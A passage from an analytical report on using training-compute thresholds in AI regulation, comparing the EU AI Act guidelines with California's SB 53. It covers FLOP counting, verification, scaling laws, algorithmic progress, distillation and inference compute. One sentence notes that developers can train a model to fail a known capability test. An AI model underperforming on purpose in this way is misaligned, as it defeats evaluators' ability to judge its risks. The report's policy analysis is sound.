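| Failed runs and experiments | Left out if people only drew lessons from them | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Parameters that stay inactive | No explicit rule | Not mentioned |
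| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | No adjustment for precision |

The two texts are most alike on post-training, the training that follows the first large run. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after that run begins as work on the same model, even after release. A model released after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training can therefore cross the EU threshold later if its developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Producing the attempts takes compute without changing any parameters, but this compute presumably counts under the Commission's general rule because the training depends on it. Developers often train a separate reward model to do the scoring. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the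 reward model, and California's definition doesn't address it.

Synthetic data can take more compute to produce than to train on. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 20 trillion tokens and keeps the best 2 trillion. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the 2 trillion kept tokens takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the rejected tokens, on the grounds that the developer needed them all to find the good ones. If the developer keeps none of the tokens, however, the work may qualify as a failed experiment and add nothing to the total.

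Failed training runs raise a similar problem. A developer that abandons a run after 2 × 10^25 FLOP and starts again from scratch can leave those operations out of the EU total, because only what its staff learned carries over. If it starts the new run from the old parameters, it has to count the earlier operations. The guidelines don't address training steps lost in a crash, although the general rule suggests leaving them out, since nothing from them remains in the model. In California, lawyers could dispute whether an abandoned attempt is part of "the original training run".

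In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates 10 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24. The EU counts both but not the teacher's training, so the student's total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. With the teacher's training included, it would be about 4.6 × 10^25. The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. If the data in this example were public, the student's total would fall to 1.8 × 10^24, the same as under a literal reading of SB 53.

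The largest gap in the guidelines concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any token, and 20 trillion training tokens, the design formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if all parameters are counted and 6 × 10^24 if only the active ones are. The higher figure exceeds both the EU and California thresholds, while the lower exceeds neither. The Commission defines P as the *total* number of parameters, but offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This suggests the lower figure, since inactive parameters do no arithmetic. SB 53 also refers to operations, which suggests the same reading.

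Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, which makes calculations faster but less exact. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8 bits can finish the same run in about half the time. The operation count stays the same, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The developer must, however, use the chip's 8-bit peak speed in the hardware formula. If it measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then multiplies by the 16-bit peak, it will report about half the true figure. SB 53 explicitly covers integer operations, while the EU Act refers only to floating-point ones. A developer that trained a model in integer arithmetic might therefore be able to argue that those operations don't count under the EU Act, but it could not argue this under SB 53.

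### The 10^23 indicator

The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The final test is still whether the model can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it produces text and was trained with 10^24 FLOP. One that only plays chess or models the weather also fails the second part of the indicator.

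To set the figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates show why it preferred compute to a parameter count. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below that level because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion.

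The working paper for the guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative because academics and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

The Commission counts compute more narrowly for the 10^23 FLOP indicator than for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. A developer that uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private synthetic data therefore stays below the indicator, although the total exceeds 10^23.

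These rules appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's page for the guidelines has only the version of 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the figure as 10^23 at the end of July 2026. The law firm describes the old rules, although it gives the guidelines two different dates in 2026, which could suggest a new edition. The Commission's AI Office has also published answers to common questions about compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

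### Modifying another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification changes the original significantly. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a medical software company takes a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold, one third of that, is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The company trains the model on 200 billion tokens of medical text, which takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or just over 1% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

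The result can change if the original developer keeps its training compute secret. When a company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The medical company's 8.4 × 10^22 exceeds this, so it becomes a provider. The fallback threshold is about 63 times lower than the one based on the model's actual compute, and it applies to the medical company even though the original developer withheld the figure. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25.

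A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed at the draft stage that no existing modification was large enough to trigger those duties. The final guidelines say that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, but that more may as companies spend more on them. The rule has a gap, since several companies could modify a model in turn, each adding a quarter of the original's compute, without any of them becoming a provider.

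California has no equivalent rule. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 dropped that threshold and defines a frontier developer as someone who has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP modifying another developer's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, it becomes a provider in the EU because it has used more than a third of the original compute, but on a literal reading of SB 53 it is not a frontier developer in California.

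### Who can check the figure

A developer's own staff are best placed to know the total compute, because they have the logs of every job, the size of the model and the number of tokens. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify a compute figure.

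In the EU, a developer that notifies the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must state the training compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity to follow up is limited, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

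SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports. A company just below the 10^26 threshold does not have to publish a report under the law, so outsiders have no figure to dispute. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model meets the definition.

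Employees could expose a false figure. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations.

Cloud companies' billing records offer the best outside check available today. They show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. The invoice for the hardware example above would show 28.8 million chip-hours. Since no chip can exceed its peak speed, the run cannot have taken more than 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. An auditor would need the utilisation rate to calculate the actual figure of 4.1 × 10^25, but could use the ceiling alone to identify a developer that had reported more than the chips could do, or to confirm that a small customer was far below a threshold.

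Ansari considers such records usable now, but they do not cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company can add up a developer's purchases from several providers. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help only if the companies also shared information with each other. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its use of power and network capacity. Classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their workloads.

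Researchers outside the industry, such as Epoch AI, estimate training compute from public information. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, these researchers can use the design formula to approximate the compute of the main run. Otherwise they have to reconstruct it from the hardware. Suppose they know that a developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, but can only place the duration between 60 and 90 days and utilisation between 30% and 50%. Their estimate then runs from 3.1 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips could also be between 15,000 and 30,000, the range widens to between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of five. Private synthetic data and reinforcement learning may add compute that outsiders cannot see. Such estimates can identify an unreported model far above a threshold, but they are too imprecise to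 settle a dispute about a model near it.

Electricity use is even cruder evidence. A large training run draws high power steadily for weeks, and inspectors could use meters or infrared images to find an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can look the same, and Ansari found no published study of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

A more direct approach is to have the chips count their own operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that do this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined developer could tamper with them. Other designs would put a secure processor in a tamper-proof case around the chip, or spread thousands of small security circuits across it. None of these designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years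 to develop a secure version, and that it would then take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

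## The case for training compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider training compute the best available metric for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. They rest much of their case on its practicality and concede that it is a "very crude proxy for risk". However, regulators cannot easily check a training-compute figure, and the rules for calculating one leave room for disagreement.

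### Why compute is practical

Models trained with more compute usually make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors usually do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. It will probably also have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its mistakes do more harm too. Heim and Koessler consider this link between compute and risk the most important property of compute and perhaps the most controversial.

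Developers can easily calculate training compute from records they already keep. It is a single number that means the same thing from year to year, whereas benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, quickly go out of date. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, so it can trigger precautions that are useful only if they are in place early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, when it could already have been stolen.

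When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company can confirm how many the developer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Outsiders need much more access to test a model's abilities.

Heim and Koessler also think compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can train a model to fail a known capability test. Heim and Koessler are right about the main training run, but the rules for counting compute outside that run are easier to exploit, as the EU's treatment of distilled models shows.

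### Compute against other metrics

Heim and Koessler rate eleven metrics on these properties, using their own first-pass judgments rather than measurements. The table shows six of them, including "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training? | Outside verification |
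|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

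Training compute has the best rating, or shares it, in every column except correlation with risk.

Parameter count is as easy to obtain as training compute, but a mixture-of-experts design can raise it without making the model more capable, and developers can remove parameters after training with little loss of ability. Scores on capability tests are closer to what regulators care about. However, small changes in a question's wording can alter them, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The number of users tracks accidents and some misuse, but it doesn't measure the risk from a model stolen before release.

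Direct risk estimates would be ideal if anyone could make them reliably. But there is little historical data on harm from general-purpose AI and a huge number of possible scenarios, so the estimates depend on expert judgment and take a lot of work. Heim and Koessler would use them to inform decisions about models that a regulator is already examining.

### What the scaling law predicts

The main evidence that compute tracks capability comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures prediction error: the lower the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher its loss. Their formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built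 to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters (not the number of chips, as in the hardware formula), and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Its fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
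- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Since training compute C is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more tokens. The law implies that the best size is N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.34. For 10^25 FLOP, that gives 117 billion parameters and 14.3 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then:

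L = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.17 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.43 × 10^13)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.070 + 0.085 = 1.845

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table gives the lowest loss that each set of constants predicts for a given amount of compute.

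| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.799 | 1.880 |

With either set of constants, ten times more compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the part above E). But the two predictions for 10^25 differ by 0.067, about as much as the drop in loss that the original constants predict from a tenfold increase in compute. The law is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting the exact loss of any one of them. The predicted loss also falls smoothly through 10^25 and 10^26, so the law can justify using compute as a trigger but not any particular threshold.

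These figures are also far outside the original data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on up to about 500 billion tokens, and training the largest model on the most tokens would have needed only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted.

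Developers don't always choose the split that minimises loss. Many train a small model on far more tokens than the scaling law recommends because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model with only 30 billion parameters, the 2024 constants predict a loss of 1.946. A developer using the best split could reach that loss with less than a fifth of the compute. Training compute therefore indicates the best result a developer could have achieved with a given method, but the actual model may be weaker.

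Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the scaling law covers only pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote. EU and California law also count later training, which seems wiser now that reinforcement learning can take a much larger share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

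Benchmark scores are a more practical check than loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On average, ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. However, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the models.

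Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best-scoring models' performance to compute. That supports using compute to identify the most advanced models, but the percentage is uncertain. It comes from breaking down the scores of individual top models, including GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The outside estimate they use is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, several times what Sacks gave for the leading models in November 2026. When they leave out such estimates, compute is still the main driver of progress among top models. They excluded reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

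### From lower loss to a dangerous ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it shows little about how well a model handles any one subject. Suppose one token in a million of the test text concerns growing dangerous viruses, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. Its overall loss falls by 0.000002, too little to notice. Overall loss can also fall a great deal while the model learns nothing new about viruses.

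Some abilities appear suddenly as compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and that scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The model's skill at each step may have improved smoothly, but a person who wants help with a weapon cares whether the whole task works. A regulator who knows only the training compute cannot tell whether a model can reliably complete the whole task.

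The risk an ability poses also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders can use it too and how well institutions cope with attacks. Compute is therefore connected to risk by three imperfect links, from compute to loss, from loss to ability and from ability to risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

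### A first filter

In general, cruder metrics should trigger lighter duties that are easier to reverse. Because compute is a crude measure of risk, Heim and Koessler want it to decide only which models need closer examination. A developer whose model passes the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protection against theft, could apply from the start, but the developer could drop them if the tests found no danger.

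Other regulators already screen this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the risk more thoroughly only if it does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, similarly required developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and test results, but not to adopt particular safeguards. The EU Act goes further by requiring risk mitigation above 10^25. Heim and Koessler still consider it mostly consistent with their proposal, because the measures can depend on test results and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

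They defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models but are unsure about specialised biology models, which need far less compute and have less well-established scaling laws. They would not use compute to trigger rules on discrimination, copyright or liability, where the harm does not depend on the size of the training run. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise treat compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools that serve different functions and cannot replace one another.

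Even some people who doubt that compute thresholds are enough support this limited claim. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but not a way to govern what happens to a model afterwards. However, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a field divided between researchers who favour compute thresholds, those who would avoid them and those who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

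The filter principle is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, since their developers have to do some testing and paperwork but can avoid the more expensive safeguards. It helps much less with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to examine them and the second stage therefore cannot correct their omission.

### The legal case

*The Role of Compute Thresholds*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, also recommends compute as a trigger for further scrutiny, for largely the same reasons. It also analyses how lawyers, courts and agencies could use the figure. The code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 refers to "the most advanced AI systems". A company can't tell from a phrase like that whether a rule applies to it, but it could from a compute threshold. Capability tests are less predictable,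 since there is no standard method and two competent evaluators may disagree.

Training compute could also matter where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court considering whether the developer could have foreseen the harm could treat very high training compute as one sign that the developer should have expected a powerful model and guarded it accordingly. If a company has publicly promised to match its security to a model's risk, a court could use the amount of compute to help decide how much security the company owed. The US Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as a sign that a medical product needs another review.

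These are suggestions about what courts and agencies might do, not what they have done. The argument about foreseeability seems the weakest because compute doesn't indicate which harm a model might cause. A developer just below a statutory threshold could also cite the threshold as evidence that legislators saw no special danger in models like its own.

### Sparing small developers

Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts most companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so compliance would be a small part of their costs.

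The main alternative to a compute trigger, relying only on a model's measured abilities, could be much harder on start-ups. Without any thresholds, developers would have to test every new model, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. If a thorough test cost $200,000, it would add 40% to the cost of a $500,000 training run, but only 0.3% to the cost of a $70 million run.

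This is a strong argument against testing every model, but it doesn't favor compute over other triggers, since a revenue condition could also exempt small companies. The argument also depends on how high the threshold is. A well-funded start-up can afford $7 million for a 10^25 run, and Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers therefore has some merit, and it will get stronger each year if the threshold doesn't change. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* assumes that the threshold will slowly rise.

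However, a higher threshold lets more of the dangerous models go unexamined. One compromise is two thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower one and heavier duties at the higher. For example, a 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register them and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to have a safety plan and a permit.

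## Where training compute stops predicting capability

A compute threshold exempts every model below it, which is safe only if dangerous models need a lot of training compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the first full case against relying on that assumption. Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which builds its own language models.

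### Hooker's critique

Hooker called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers had learned to get more ability out of each FLOP, mainly through cleaner data and better training methods, and were also improving models after training in ways that FLOP counts don't include. She doubted that anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale, and she noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, already occurred in models far below both thresholds.

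Her main evidence came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score. Over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. These comparisons are limited evidence about training compute, which depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens.

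Two of her complaints are now out of date. She wrote that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold, but Grok 3 passed it about seven months later. She also complained that the rules didn't say how to count FLOP, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled many questions about counting.

Her central claim has held up better, though less well for the very best models. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with most of the performance of top-scoring models up to March 2025, but also found that a single company's models differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. That gap is much larger than the factor of ten between the EU and California thresholds. Across the whole dataset, training compute varied by a factor of more than 1,300 between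 the 5th and 95th percentiles. Compute is therefore useful for distinguishing a huge model from a tiny one, but it is a poor way to rank two models whose totals differ by a factor of ten.

Hooker recommended resetting the threshold each year to a percentile of the training compute used for released models, and adding an index that combines several measures of risk. The threshold would rise as the leading companies used more compute, so it would not address her main concern, that small models are becoming more capable, and regulators would have to rely on the index to identify those models.

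### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how fast this happens, using over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

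L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters (N) and data (D) more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss shrinks at the rate g + h. That compute halves every ln 2/(g + h) years, which came to 8.4 months.

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (log2(10), or about 3.3, halvings). A result that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2024 would take 10^25 by April 2026, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

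The preprint of Ho and colleagues' paper gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which means the tenfold fall takes between 17 months and nearly four years. The published version has a wider interval, 2 to 22 months, at only 90% confidence. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so the figure now mostly describes past progress.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for 179 models. It assumes that a model's score equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b rises as methods improve. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was estimated at 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of k is weak because it is an average from only three Llama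 families of four models each. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter also by Anson Ho, puts the yearly factor at around 10 once post-training is included. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and he suggests that his answer might vary from day to day.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using the author's own weights gives 60. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have produced absurd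 figures as high as 30,000.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds progress of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Part of the gap between estimates comes from how they define progress, since Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
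|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 59 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |

Three of the five papers have the same lead author, so they are less independent than they look. Even so, a regulator who wants a threshold of 10^26 to keep covering the same level of ability can't tell from this evidence whether it will need to be cut tenfold after seven months or after five years.

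One reply is that the gains may not reach small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that most of the algorithmic improvement came from a few changes that help more as runs get larger. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the gain from better hardware. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25.

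This offers little reassurance about existing thresholds, because a 10^25 FLOP run is already large enough to benefit. It matters more for the scenario in *The Closing Window* (2026), where a dangerous model eventually needs no more than a single consumer chip and compute-based rules stop working altogether. The evidence for that scenario is also limited, because the experiments stayed at or below 10^18 FLOP and the results for larger runs are extrapolations.

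The same AI capability may become less dangerous over time. If defenders use newer models to find and fix software flaws, a model that could break into many systems in 2024 may break into few in 2026. Instructions for growing a virus don't go out of date so easily. Algorithmic progress is therefore a stronger objection to compute thresholds aimed at biological weapons than to those aimed at hacking.

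### Distillation

A student model needs less training than its teacher because the teacher has already extracted the useful patterns from raw text. The teacher's outputs are cleaner than that text, and a developer can target them at the skills it wants. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below both the EU and California thresholds. That is a big assumption, since DistilBERT was far smaller than today's models and had a much narrower range of skills.

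Distillation can also make a developer look more efficient than it is. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, but the study calculates compute only from a model's own parameters and training tokens. Some of the apparent advantage may come from compute that went into other models.

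Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that if a teacher model exceeded the threshold, a regulator could have examined it and learned what its students might do, because distillation mostly passes on abilities the teacher already has. But the duties that the threshold triggers for the teacher don't carry over to the student. A company in another country can train a student on a public model's outputs, and the new model may lack whatever safeguards the teacher had.

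The law could close the gap by counting the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total, which the EU's counting rules do not do. Every student of a large model would then exceed the threshold, including a small customer-service model that can do little more than answer questions about parcels.

### Post-training

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the recent growth in capability to reinforcement learning on existing models. After GPT-4, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by roughly another factor of ten to make GPT-4.5, which it later retired. It produced the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 through reinforcement learning instead.

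GPT-5 is the clearest case outside Anthropic of a better model that took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis concluding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. On the ability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best score was rising by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published either compute total, and some of GPT-5's lead comes from the time it spends reasoning through each question.

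The timing across the industry fits this account. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. It also observes that capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute.

California and the EU already count post-training compute, so a developer can't escape their thresholds simply by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. But their totals count every FLOP equally, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same compute. Suppose one developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on pre-training alone, and another uses 8 × 10^25 on pre-training and 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.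 Only the first developer's model is a frontier model under California law, though the second's may well be more capable.

### Inference compute

A trained model can do better on a hard question, without any more training compute, if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem 2% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

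Generating extra answers takes little computation compared with training. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 2,000-token answer, at two operations per parameter per token. A thousand such answers take 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

*Beyond Training* reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them ties duties to inference. It suggests that a result requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used more compute when it runs. That example is hypothetical, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed by about a factor of 10. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a developer that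 cut training compute a hundredfold would need 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer.

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that few companies could afford to pay a hundred times the usual price per answer for millions of customers. But an attacker may need only one good answer and would gladly pay that much for it.

Using inference compute to make repeated attempts helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack got into the system. A novice with 100 different recipes for a pathogen needs slow, dangerous laboratory work to find the one that works. Inference compute therefore weakens training-compute thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, the reverse of the pattern for algorithmic progress.

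### Specialised models

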